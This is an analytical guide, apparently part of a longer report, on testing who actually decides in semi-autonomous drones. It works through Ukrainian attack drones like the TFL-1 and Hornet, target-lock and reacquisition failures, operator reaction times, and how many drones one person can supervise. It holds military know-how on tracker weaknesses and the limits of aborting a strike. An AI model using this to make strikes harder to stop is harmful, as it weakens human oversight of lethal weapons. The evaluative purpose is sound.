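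It is harder to tell who made a decision when a person wrote a rule and software applies it. The Latvian interceptor Blaze destroys itself if its link breaks, according to UNIAN. The software has only one possible response, so the people who designed the rule made the decision in advance. If the rule were instead "attack the nearest vehicle", its designers couldn't know which vehicle that would be, so the software would choose the vehicle. A useful check is whether the person who set the rule could have named the outcome beforehand. The crew that launched the drone at Zaporizhzhia probably could not have, if the investigators' account is right.

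"Information" means what the decision-maker had at that moment, including anything the software had already done to it. benborges.xyz (2025) summarises the German newspaper Bild's analysis of strike videos from Ukraine's Azov corps. The display in these videos puts green boxes around possible targets and purple boxes around objects the software has already recognised. A target turns red once the operator approves the attack. An operator who looks only at the boxes is choosing from the software's selection, so the assessor should note how clear the underlying picture was and what the software had drawn on it.

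The deadline should be an event, such as the pilot handing over control or the bomb leaving the drone. The number of seconds the operator has before that event is a separate measurement.

The assessor then repeats the exercise for each operating mode, because changing the mode can change who decides. The Fourth Law's TFL-1, a guidance module that fits many FPV drones, has three modes according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*: green for manual tracking, red for AI targeting, and blue for a neural-network mode tuned for armoured targets. Most rows of the table will stay the same, so the assessor only needs new entries for those that differ.

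Link loss should have its own column, even if the manual treats it as an emergency. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes break the Hornet attack drone's Starlink connection. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* repeats his remark. The operator of such a drone can therefore lose contact with it during an attack even without jamming.

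An operator can also be left with only minor decisions. Ukraine's defence ministry says that in the final phase of an attack by the LITAVR drone, the operator controls only the speed and everything else is automatic. If that is accurate, the operator is busy until impact but may have no say over what the drone hits.

### Three tests

The tests need a closed range, a drone without explosives and an independent way to stop it. The assessor should not count that way of stopping the drone as part of the operator's control unless drones in service also have it. A bench test, in which the assessor feeds simulated video to the onboard computer and records its steering commands, is cheaper. It can show which object the software follows, but not whether a real dive would break the link.

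In the **silence test**, the operator gives commands up to an agreed point and then does nothing, while the link and screen keep working. If the drone circles until its battery runs low and then flies home, the attack needs the operator's consent. If it attacks after a ten-second countdown, the operator has only a veto. The operator has to stay silent until the flight ends, because a drone that waits for two minutes may still act after three.

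The assessor should repeat the test before the operator marks a target, between marking and confirming it, and after the drone has locked on. A drone may wait at the first two points and proceed at the third. Waiting shows that the drone needs approval, but doesn't show whether the operator checks anything before giving it.

In a link-cut test, the assessor cuts the drone's connection to its operator at each stage of the mission and observes which decisions the drone can still make. The video and command links can fail separately, so each needs its own trial, as does satellite positioning. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, a representative of the drone maker KrattWorks says that its drone can either return home or fly on through the jamming until it regains satellite positioning. A drone that can make this choice about its route may still be unable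 to choose a target.

When a drone loses its link, who chooses the target can depend on what is within the drone's reach. In Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, some drones lost their signal. According to Ukraine, they used AI to continue along planned routes, and their warheads activated automatically when the drones detected their targets. If a route led to one particular aircraft, the planners had chosen it, but if it led to a row of aircraft, the software may have chosen which one to hit. A trial that cuts the link with only one object on the range can't distinguish between these cases.

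**The changed-scene test.** After the operator's last command, the assessor changes something that could affect the choice, and observes whether the drone keeps to the operator's choice or makes a new one. There are three basic versions:

- **Move the target.** A drone that follows the marked car is making a contextual response. A drone that flies to the spot where the car used to be has kept to a place instead of an object, which may not be what the operator meant.
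- **Add a similar object.** The assessor drives a second car of the same model past the first. If the drone switches to it, the software has replaced the operator's choice.
- **Bring in a bystander.** This should be a dummy, with a heater inside if the drone has a thermal camera.

The bystander version is the hardest to interpret. A drone that hits the marked car despite the dummy has followed the operator's choice, but the operator might have chosen differently after seeing a person there. If the drone breaks off because the operator had set a rule to stop for anyone within 20 metres, the operator made that decision in advance. If it breaks off because the software weighed the risk by a method the operator knew nothing about, the software made an independent decision, perhaps a good one. The test identifies who decided but doesn't assess whether the decision was right.

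Changing the scene after cutting the link is especially informative, because the operator can no longer correct the drone. One run is not enough, since a small difference in light or angle can change the software's output. A tracker that switches to the wrong car in one run out of ten, on average, would still make no mistakes in ten runs about a third of the time.

### How target lock works

The changed-scene test matters most for target lock. UNIAN and Dnes.bg, both citing Business Insider, report that the guidance that keeps a drone on its marked target may be a simple pre-programmed process or may use AI. The Institute for the Study of War describes the underlying technique, machine vision, as recognition software that stores an image of the target.

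When the operator marks a truck, a typical tracker stores a description of that part of the picture, such as its shape, colours and texture. In the next video frame, it searches near the old position for the area that best matches the description. It then steers the drone to keep that area in the intended place in the picture, updates the description and repeats the process.

The updates are necessary because the target's appearance changes. A truck looks ten times as wide from 50 metres as it does from 500, and it may turn. But if a passing car covers part of the truck for a few frames, the updates may gradually replace the software's description of the truck with one of the car.

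Tracking a target is easy for software as long as the target stays in view. Latent AI's *Latent field tactical suite* (2026), a manufacturer's brochure, claims tracking at 30 frames a second. At that rate, a truck driving at 36 km/h moves about 33 centimetres between frames, so the software only has to search a small area, which is unlikely to contain another truck. Bohdan Sas of the Ukrainian drone firm Buntar Aerospace told Business Insider that final lock-on and guidance are relatively easy to automate, and that developers can build them with OpenCV, a free computer-vision library, and a machine-learning algorithm. A building, like the Bumblebee's warehouse, is even easier to track because it doesn't move.

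The hard case is reacquisition, when the software loses the target and has to find it again. Suppose the truck drives behind a barn for three seconds. It could now be up to 30 metres from where it disappeared, and it may have turned or stopped. The software has to search a larger area, which may contain another truck.

A simplified calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose the software scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for appearance and for closeness to the expected position, and multiplies the two. The marked truck comes out from behind the barn side-on, so it looks different and is not quite where the software expected it. Another truck happens to be driving along the expected path:

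| Candidate | Appearance | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked truck | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Other truck | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The drone follows the other truck. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the software would have followed the marked truck if that truck had driven straight on. Setting a minimum score doesn't solve the problem. With a minimum of 0.5, the software would reject the marked truck even if it were the only one there. Lowering the minimum to 0.4 would let the drone find the marked truck again, but the software would also accept more wrong vehicles.

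Whether a tracker stays on the object the operator chose depends heavily on what its software stores. Latent AI contrasts its product, which it says can follow any object the operator selects, with trackers that "lock to a class". If a tracker stores only the class "truck", two trucks are equally good matches. FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, also a maker's description, claims reliable reacquisition after the target is completely hidden or the signal is lost. It describes the advantage as moving from the operator to "system-level decision-making". A buyer would need to know how often such a system resumes on the wrong object.

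A switch to the wrong truck counts as a decision because the operator chose a truck that was in view and left open what the drone should do if it disappeared. The software settled that question, which determined which truck the drone hit. If the drone follows the right truck but a gust of wind makes it miss, that is an error of execution, not a new decision. The table therefore needs a separate row for "Which object to follow after losing the target."

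### A drone with the TFL-1 module

According to The Fourth Law, the operator selects the target before the TFL-1 module takes over. DroneXL (2026) describes the same division for the Kolibri drone that carries the module, and adds that nobody has claimed the drone hunts for targets by itself.

The Lupynis demonstration that NPR watched was in effect a silence test starting at lock-on, after which the drone no longer needed the pilot's consent to continue. The company's staff ran it, and NPR mentions no second car that could have confused the tracker. A fuller assessment would also include a test where the silence starts before the pilot selects a target. If the maker's account is right, the drone should not attack in that test.

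The result of a link-cut test should depend on when the link is cut. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a drone that loses its control link to jamming can switch to a cruise mode, in which it continues along its trajectory until control returns. It doesn't choose a target in this mode. An assessor still needs to find out what happens if control never returns, including where the drone comes down. If the link is cut after lock-on, the drone continues to the marked target.

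The changed-scene test matters most here because the published results don't cover it. UAS Vision reports hits in all of the first ten trial launches, but a success rate of about 50 per cent in one brigade's first 20 combat uses. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a combat hit rate of around 80 per cent. A drone with a true hit rate of 75 per cent would hit ten times out of ten in about 6 per cent of such trials, so the trial result doesn't establish a near-perfect hit rate. More importantly, a hit rate doesn't show whether the drone hit the object the pilot had marked. Defence Matters reports that the headline figures haven't been independently verified and that no data on false locks has been published. There is little positive evidence on tracking. RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, reports that a soldier involved in the trials saw the module track a moving target from 400 metres.

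The assessor should design some trials around the module's features. The company says its system can determine the type of a still or moving target and fly to its centre, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025). If the pilot marks a truck's bonnet and the drone hits the middle of the truck, that is a contextual response, but if the pilot marks a doorway and the drone hits a car parked beside it, the software has made a new choice. The assessor should also test the blue mode with two tanks of the same model, in case its tuning for armoured vehicles makes the tracker more likely to accept the wrong one.

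The table has to name the exact module and software version because related products can assign the same decision differently. With the TFL-2 bombing module, the operator designates a target and activates attack mode. The module then calculates the release point, drops the bomb and returns control to the operator. The operator still chooses the target, but the software decides when to release the bomb, after which nobody can change the outcome. The Fourth Law's public roadmap lists autonomous search and destroy as a later stage, in which the software would choose the target.

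### The Hornet

The Hornet is a fixed-wing attack drone with a wingspan of about 2.2 metres, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, writes that Ukraine has used it since spring 2025 and that it locks on from an average of 300 to 500 metres. The manufacturer discloses very little, so he relied on open sources and Russian analyses of wreckage. Published accounts disagree about who chooses the target:

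- Shumlianskyi writes that on-screen prompts name the types of target detected and the operator independently decides which to attack.
- Euromaidan Press (2026) writes that the Hornet designates the targets and the operator's job is just to approve them.
- George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, says that the drone can select its target independently once it enters Russian territory.
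- RIAMO's *Hornet*, a Russian press article citing the website Avia.pro, claims that the operator loads reference images before launch and the drone determines the priority target. If the link fails completely, the drone supposedly heads for the target's last known coordinates and starts its own search.

None of these accounts is based on a published controlled test, and the RIAMO claim is unverified. Zhluktenko says the systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop. He has relevant experience, but he serves on the side that uses the drone. The accounts could all be partly true if crews use different modes or software versions.

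The tests could distinguish between these accounts. Having the operator give no input, with several trucks on the range and a working link, would show whether the Hornet waits for a decision. Cutting the link before anyone has marked a target would show whether it can find one by itself. An extra trial, with a vehicle that the software doesn't flag, is needed to distinguish between Shumlianskyi's version and Euromaidan Press's. If the operator can mark and attack that vehicle, the prompts are only advice; otherwise, the software determines which vehicles the operator can attack.

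According to NV, Russian troops have painted vehicles in black and white stripes because they believe this confuses the Hornet's target acquisition. A Ukrainian source dismisses the idea. But the same problem would arise if the paint did stop the software from flagging a truck and the operator could only approve flagged targets, because the operator could not choose to attack that truck.

Shumlianskyi also reports that in some cases the Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry. The software may have switched targets by itself, or an operator with a working link may have redirected the drone. To tell which, an investigator would need to know the state of the link and the operator's commands at the moment of the change. He also mentions what look like errors of execution, misses in which the automatic lock-on failed to account for small obstacles.

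Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian drone designer quoted in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), says that the Hornet has no "smart AI", only preset algorithms for navigation and recognition. Even if he is right, the sophistication of the software doesn't determine who decides, because a simple preset rule can select a target, while a sophisticated neural network may only follow the truck an operator marked.

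### A delivery drone that has to land early

The same procedure works for a civil flight. Suppose the delivery drone that had to choose between a lawn, a flat roof and a car park is set to abandon its delivery when the battery falls to 15 per cent. Its software then highlights the site it scores as safest and gives the remote pilot ten seconds to pick another.

The company's flight planners decided when to abandon the delivery by setting the battery limit before take-off. The pilot has only a veto over the landing site, because in a silence test the drone lands at the highlighted site once the ten seconds are up. In a link-cut test, the pilot loses the veto as well.

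In the changed-scene test, the pilot picks the lawn and the assessor then places a dummy on it. If the drone moves to an empty corner of the lawn, it is still carrying out the pilot's choice. If it flies to the car park, it has made its own decision. That may well be safer than landing on the lawn, but the company can't claim that the pilot chose the car park.

The company could take this decision back from the software by approving only one emergency site for each stretch of the route. The planners would then have chosen the site before take-off. If the company approved three sites per stretch, the software would still choose among them.

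### The completed decision table

The table covers an FPV drone with the TFL-1 module and the hypothetical delivery drone. The TFL-1 entries combine makers' claims, press accounts and inferences from how trackers generally work, so an assessor should treat them as predictions to test. "Unknown" means that a test would have to find the answer.

| Decision | Who settles it while the link works | On what information | Until when a human can change it | After link loss | Basis |
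|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TFL-1:** where to fly before lock-on | Commander and pilot | Orders, reconnaissance, live video | Until the link fails | Drone holds its trajectory until control returns | Maker's claim, relayed by Ukraine's Arms Monitor |
| **TFL-1:** which object to attack | Pilot, within orders | Live video | At least until lock-on; later changes unknown | After lock-on, the pilot's choice stands unless the tracker switches | Maker's claim; NPR saw one demonstration |
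| **TFL-1:** whether to start the attack | Pilot, with the commander's authority | Live video, orders | Until the pilot hands over control | Before lock-on, no attack should start | Maker's claim; link-cut test needed |
| **TFL-1:** how to steer to the target | Software | Onboard camera | Unknown | Software | NPR saw one demonstration |
| **TFL-1:** which object to follow after losing the target | Probably software | Probably the stored description and last position | Unknown; depends on whether the pilot can mark the target again | Software alone | Inference; Defence Matters notes that no false-lock rates are public |
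| **TFL-1:** whether to break off after lock-on | Pilot, if the module accepts the command | Live video | Until the link fails, at the latest | No human | Inference; abort command needs testing |
| **Delivery:** when to abandon the delivery | Flight planners, through the 15% limit | Battery charge | Until take-off | The same limit applies | Hypothetical |
| **Delivery:** where to land | Software, unless the pilot picks another site | Camera images; pilot sees three sites | Until the ten seconds end | Software | Hypothetical |
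| **Delivery:** whether to change site if a person appears | Software | Onboard camera | Unknown; depends on whether the pilot can take over | Software | Hypothetical |

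## Measuring whether the operator can intervene in time

The decision table gives each decision a deadline, and a few seconds can determine whether the operator meets it. The time available, called the *decision window*, runs from when the operator could first know that a decision is due until nothing can change the outcome. Within that window, the picture has to reach the screen, the operator has to respond and the aircraft has to carry out the command.

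### Six delays between an event and the aircraft's response

Suppose a drone is diving at a parked car and a child runs up to the car. Six delays pass before the drone turns away:

1. Video delay: the picture of the child travels from the camera to the operator's screen.
2. Noticing: the operator sees that something has changed.
3. Judging: the operator works out what it is and what to do about it.
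4. Acting: the operator presses the abort button or moves the stick.
5. Command delay: the command travels to the drone.
6. Aircraft response: the drone moves far enough off its path to miss.

Engineers call the full video delay, from lens to screen, "glass-to-glass" latency. *UAV Immersive Video Streaming* (2023) divides it into camera, encoding, network, decoding and display delays, so a manufacturer that quotes only the delay of its radio link leaves out four of the five parts. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) notes that the camera's frame rate and video compression can also add significantly to the total delay in remotely driven cars.

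An assessor can measure the whole delay from camera to screen by putting a small lamp in front of the camera and a light sensor against the screen. A microcontroller flashes the lamp and times how long the flash takes to appear on the screen. *A System for High Precision Glass-to-Glass Delay Measurements in Video Communication* (Bachhuber and Steinbach, 2015) describes a system of this kind that is precise to half a millisecond. The system takes a series of independent measurements because the delay varies. At 30 frames a second, for example, a flash that just misses one frame is not captured until the next, up to 33 milliseconds later.

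An assessor who can't attach a sensor can use timestamps instead. *ReDrone5G* (2026), a field trial of drones flown over public and private 5G networks, measured how long video frames took to get from the drone's software to the ground station. This method needs synchronized clocks, and it can miss part of the delay inside the camera and the screen. For commands, the trial measured how long the ground station waited for an acknowledgment or an updated state from the drone. This round-trip time overstates the one-way delay, which is safer than understating it. But an acknowledgment doesn't prove that the aircraft has started to turn.

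These measurements apply only to the conditions tested. The figures in *AirSwarm* (2025) come from a small DJI Tello that hovered 10 metres from the ground equipment with nothing in the way. A drone several kilometres away, behind a hill and under jamming, must be tested separately.

To time the operator, the assessor needs to run trials in which something unexpected appears on the screen. The assessor records the screen and logs the controls, then measures the time from the object's appearance to the first control input. An eye tracker can show when the operator looks at the object, which roughly separates the time spent noticing it from the time spent judging it. The total time is more reliable because people can look at an object without recognising it.

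To time the aircraft's response, the assessor sends the abort command while the drone is flying at full attack speed on a closed range, and measures how long it takes to move a safe distance off its path. The assessor can check the measured time with basic physics. A drone that accelerates sideways at *a* metres per second squared needs √(2*d*/*a*) seconds to move *d* metres, so at 5 m/s² it needs 2 seconds to move 10 metres.

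Published values for these delays come from several fields. *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017) gives link delays from an experiment in immersive drone flying. The FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) lists the delay at each stage for pilots of crewed aircraft who see another aircraft on a collision course. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars.

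| Delay | Published value | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.048 s | FPV camera and goggles (*Embodied Flight with a Drone*) |
| Video | About 0.175 s | Tello over Wi-Fi (*AirSwarm*) |
| Noticing | 1.1 s | Crewed pilots seeing and recognising an aircraft (FAA) |
| Judging | 9.0 s | Crewed pilots realising the danger and choosing a direction (FAA) |
| Acting | 0.4 s | Crewed pilots' muscular reaction (FAA) |
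| Noticing, judging and acting together | Study means from 0.69 to 19.79 s, average 2.72 s | Drivers taking over (*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*) |
| Command | 0.004 to 0.066 s, mean 0.026 s | Tello over Wi-Fi (*AirSwarm*) |
| Command and reply | 0.057 s | Fastest radio module tested (*Embodied Flight with a Drone*) |
| Aircraft response | 2.0 s | Crewed aircraft (FAA) |

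When the link works, the human delays are far longer than the electronic ones. In the FAA's table, judging takes 9 of the 12.5 seconds. A clearer picture might save several seconds, compared with perhaps a tenth of a second from a faster radio. The FAA took its figures from a Canadian accident report that cites US Navy data. They describe pilots looking out of a cockpit, so they can only suggest what to expect from a drone operator at a screen.

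The driver figures need even more care, because a takeover may involve hardly any judgement. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a study of alerts for drone controllers, discusses an experiment that gave drivers either four or six seconds' warning of fog. Reactions didn't differ significantly between the two warning times, which suggests that drivers grabbed the wheel immediately, without assessing the situation. An operator who reacts within a second may likewise have skipped the judging stage.

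The same review describes drivers who reacted faster with less warning but drove better with more. Response time therefore depends on the warning given, and the assessor should measure it with the window that the real mission allows. The operator's prior activity also matters. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that drivers who were more aware of their situation made faster immediate responses, such as looking back at the road. Trials should include an operator who has just turned to this drone from another task, if that happens in service.

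### Comparing the delays with the window

The operator is in time on a particular occasion if

video + noticing + judging + acting + command + response < decision window.

All of these times vary, including the window, so the assessor needs the probability that the inequality holds. Comparing averages can overstate or understate the operator's ability to intervene in time.

The average total delay doesn't show how often the operator is late. Suppose the six delays average 8.9 seconds in total, including 5 seconds for judging, and the window is 10 seconds. If judging takes 3 seconds in eight cases out of ten and 13 seconds in the other two, the total is 6.9 seconds in the easy cases and 16.9 seconds in the hard ones. The operator is then late 20 per cent of the time, even though the average leaves 1.1 seconds to spare. The hard cases may well be the ones that matter most, such as a figure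 who could be a soldier or a farmer. With a window of 8 seconds, the average would suggest that the operator is always late, but the operator would be in time in 80 per cent of cases.

The most reliable way to find the probability is to run complete trials, from the event to the aircraft's response, and count how many finish within the window. If only separate measurements exist, a computer simulation can estimate it. Each run draws one value at random from the records of each delay, adds them up, and compares the sum with a window drawn the same way. The estimate is the share of runs, out of thousands, in which the sum is shorter. This assumes that the delays are independent, which is often false. Jamming can both delay the picture and blur it, so a slow link and a slow judgement tend to occur together.

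Trials in which the operator never responds count as late. They have no response time, so an analyst can easily drop them from the data by accident, which makes the operator look faster than they really are.

As in the changed-scene test, a few successes prove little. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the operator can intervene in time at least 95 times in 100 requires 59 successes in a row.

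The assessor also needs to measure when the window opens and closes. To find the opening, the assessor can show recorded approaches to people who weren't flying, freeze the video at various distances, and note where they can reliably tell what is on the screen. A person may be unobstructed in the camera's view at 500 metres but appear as only a few grey pixels until 200 metres, in which case the window opens at 200 metres. It closes at impact, or earlier if the software stops accepting commands or the link fails.

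### A worked example

Suppose an attack drone is 500 metres from its target and flying towards it at 25 metres per second, so it will hit in 20 seconds. Assume the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator, who takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and 5 seconds to judge it and press the abort button. The command then takes 0.2 seconds to reach the drone, which takes 2 seconds to turn away. These delays add up to 8.9 seconds, during which the drone flies about 222 metres.

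The *last point of intervention* is the latest moment at which an operator's command can still change the outcome. If the operator has yet to see the problem, the drone reaches this point about 222 metres from the target, because a command prompted by anything that appears later will come too late. An operator who has already decided to abort can wait until the drone is 55 metres away, because the command and the turn take only 2.2 seconds. An operator who first sees a child at 100 metres therefore can't abort in time, even if the manufacturer's claim of "abort possible down to 55 metres" is true of the drone.

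The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Time available | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 s | 8.9 s | In time; last point about 222 m out |
| Judging and acting take 12 s | 20 s | 15.9 s | In time; last point about 398 m out |
| Judging and acting take 17 s | 20 s | 20.9 s | Too late |
| The drone flies at 40 m/s | 12.5 s | 8.9 s | In time; last point 356 m out |
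| A person first appears 200 m out | 8 s | 8.9 s | Too late |
| The FAA's times for pilot and aircraft | 20 s | 12.9 s | In time; last point about 322 m out |

Each extra second the operator takes to judge moves the last point of intervention 25 metres farther from the target. In the example, the operator has at most 16.1 seconds to judge and act before the window closes.

Losing the link has a more drastic effect. The command must reach the drone before the link fails, although the drone can finish its turn afterwards. The video delay, the operator's time to notice the problem, judge it and act, and the command delay add up to 6.9 seconds, during which the drone flies about 172 metres. If the problem is visible from 500 metres, the link must last until the drone is about 328 metres from the target. If the link fails at 350 metres, the operator can no longer prevent the strike, even though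 the drone is still 14 seconds from the target.

In an opinion article, weapons-technology expert Amy McAuliffe describes a Ukrainian FPV drone that hit a Russian tank in November 2025 after its communications link had failed. A human had selected the tank, and the drone guided itself through the final phase. The last point of intervention was no later than the link failure, so an investigator would want to know how far the drone was from the tank at that moment.

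Designers can avoid much of this problem by making the machine wait, as long as the wait comes before the last point of intervention. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a self-driving vehicle alerts a remote operator while bringing itself to a safe state, usually a standstill, and the operator connects and assesses the situation before taking over. A delivery drone could similarly hover while its pilot chooses a landing site, and the battery, rather than the distance, would then limit the pilot's time. An attack drone that circles before its dive also gives its operator more time, but it may get shot down or lose a moving target.

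### Several drones and one operator

An operator with several drones may be busy with one when another needs a decision. The usual way to estimate how many drones one person can handle uses two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a drone can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level. The number of drones is the *fan-out*:

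fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The operator can serve other drones while the first one manages by itself, and the "+ 1" is the first drone.

Suppose each drone needs a decision every 60 seconds and each decision takes 8 seconds. The interaction time is 8 seconds and the neglect time is the remaining 52, so the fan-out is 52/8 + 1 = 7.5, and one operator can serve seven drones. Ten drones create 80 seconds of work every minute, so the operator falls 20 seconds further behind each minute and has a backlog of 200 seconds after ten minutes. If every drone waits for its answer before it asks again, the backlog stops growing, but each drone gets a decision only every 80 seconds.

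Even the figure of seven holds only if the drones take turns. In practice, two of them may find something at the same moment. If requests arrive at random and each takes the same time, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the operator starts on a request:

average wait = *b* × *s* / (2 × (1 − *b*))

Here *s* is the time per decision and *b* is the share of time the operator is busy. The formula assumes drones keep sending requests whether or not the operator has answered the previous ones.

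| Drones | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 2.7 s |
| 5 | 67% | 8 s |
| 7 | 93% | 56 s |
| 10 | More than 100% | Grows without limit |

With seven drones, the operator keeps up with the work on average, but the average request waits almost a minute. If the decision window is 20 seconds, most requests may expire before the operator looks at them. A fan-out of seven therefore shows only that one person can eventually process the decisions of seven drones, not that they can intervene in time. To account for the queue, the assessor adds the waiting time to the six delays. With five drones, an average wait of 8 seconds raises the total in the worked example from 8.9 seconds to 16.9, and longer waits will often push it past 20.

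One remedy is to cap the number of priority alerts one person can receive in a given time, as The Cipher Brief recommends. At 8 seconds per decision, a cap of five alerts a minute would keep the operator busy for at most 40 seconds of every minute. But a cap only protects the operator's judgement if the software holds the remaining decisions back instead of making them itself.

### The waiting time that fan-out leaves out

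Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, showed that the simple formula overestimates how many drones a person can control, because it omits waiting time. They distinguished three sources of it. A drone waits while the operator works out what to do about it, which they count as part of the interaction time. It waits in the queue while the operator deals with another drone. It also waits when the operator hasn't realised that it needs anything, which they call a loss of situation awareness, meaning the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Their corrected formula is

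fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

where the waiting time covers the queue and the loss of awareness. In the example above, an average wait of just 5 seconds reduces the fan-out from 7.5 to 52/13 + 1 = 5.

They tested this with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones on missions to destroy air defences. Each participant used one of four planning aids, ranging from a table of times to software that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

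Drones waited a mean of 81.5 seconds for interaction, 35.0 seconds in the queue and 263.7 seconds because of loss of awareness, meaning the operator hadn't noticed a problem. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these figures don't carry over directly to a real mission, but their proportions are informative. In the busier sessions, loss of awareness accounted for 72 per cent of all waiting. In typical cases, the operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or did nothing while a drone flew into a threat area.

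When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula, the predicted number of drones an operator could control fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the planning aid. The drop was smallest with the 30-second veto, where the software did the most. The software that highlighted busy periods and suggested schedule changes led participants to spend their time perfecting the schedule and lose track of the drones. Only three people used each planning aid, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the finding that capacity fell is more convincing because waiting can only reduce it.

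Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which performance deteriorated significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that rule the operator in the example should have five drones instead of seven.

An assessor has to start timing when the problem first appears in the drone's data or on the screen. Logs of the operator's responses aren't enough, because a log that starts when the operator selects a drone leaves out the time the drone had already spent waiting.

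### Experiments with four drones and with a hundred

More automation does free the operator's time, but operators don't necessarily use that time to check the machine. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) describes an experiment in which 41 people each supervised four simulated surveillance drones on five-minute missions. The drones found 24 targets per mission, or one about every 12.5 seconds, and each target needed a label: friendly, enemy or neutral. Every participant worked under four arrangements:

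- Manual: the participant labelled each target.
- Advice: the software suggested a label, and the participant entered one.
- Consent: the software filled in a label, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- Veto: the software labelled and confirmed the target, and the participant could change the label afterwards.

Participants had significantly lower workload and stress under consent and veto than under manual and advice, and they identified more targets correctly. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on these measures. The software mislabelled two targets in every mission except the manual ones. But under veto, participants corrected the smallest share of these errors and found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed. At the end of each mission, participants had to choose a route free of enemies for a convoy. They chose wrongly four times under manual, never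 under advice, once under consent and twice under veto, which is too few errors to rank the arrangements.

The experiment measured workload and accuracy instead of response times, and more than half of the participants had never operated a drone. Still, it shows why low workload is poor evidence of control. The veto arrangement was among the least demanding for participants, but they corrected the machine less under it than under any other arrangement.

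Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Their evidence is a 2021 field exercise at Fort Campbell, part of the OFFSET programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A commander in a virtual-reality headset directed a mixed swarm of aerial and ground robots, some real and some simulated. The commander gave orders such as "watch this building", and the software could choose suitable vehicles and plan their paths.

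An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. It classified 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3 per cent, as overload. These were clustered in time. On 16 November, when visitors were watching and the team launched as many vehicles as it could, 70 of the roughly 420 estimates in the first 35 minutes were overloads. The longest unbroken overload that day lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. Ten consecutive 20-second decision windows could pass in that time, so an assessor should look at the worst period as well as the average.

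There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload with a model, even though one commander considered visual workload the largest part of the job. A more basic limitation is that the exercise measured workload, not whether the commander could have stopped a particular vehicle in time. It supports the claim that one person can direct a hundred robots by giving orders to groups, but it doesn't establish who made each robot's decisions.

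Fan-out can't settle that question either, because the formula assumes that the operator deals with one drone at a time. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) criticises older fan-out models for this assumption and for using variables that mix the robot's capability with the human's behaviour. Perkins also finds their predictions too optimistic. When one order sends 20 drones to search a village, the assessor should count the decisions that come back to the operator rather than the aircraft.

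The number of drones may also change during a mission, as some crash and others arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell when the number rose by eight and improved when it dropped by eight. After small reductions, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same, as if they hadn't yet recovered from the larger group.

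The participants were online recruits who watched for a missing dot and had no decisions to make, so the results may not apply to trained crews. They still give a reason to test the moment when an operator suddenly takes over a colleague's drones, which a trial with a constant number of drones would miss. The assessor should also schedule two urgent events a few seconds apart, since the second shows whether the operator can intervene when the queue isn't empty.

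### Why enough time is necessary but not sufficient

If the delays are longer than the window for intervening, the operator can't be the effective decision-maker at that point, however alert or well trained. It is therefore good to run the timing test first, because after a clear failure the assessor doesn't need to study the operator's judgment.

A pass is less conclusive. It shows that a command could have changed the outcome, but the operator may lack the information to choose well, or may accept the machine's advice despite having time to check it. In the four-drone experiment, participants under the veto arrangement could correct a label even after the software had confirmed it, but they left more errors in place than under consent.

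Extra time can't replace missing information. An operator who studies a blurred shape for 60 seconds may know no more than after 5. The assessor can check this by giving people the same picture with different time limits. If their accuracy stops improving after a few seconds, a longer window won't help, and the crew needs a better camera or a second drone viewing from another angle.

### Decisions made before launch

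A late veto may seem unnecessary if the operator has already decided before launch. A commander who orders an artillery shot clearly chooses what to hit, even though nobody can call back the shell. The Cipher Brief makes the related argument that accountability for drones can't rest on an operator's final click under fire, so armed forces have to build it into the whole process that leads up to that click.

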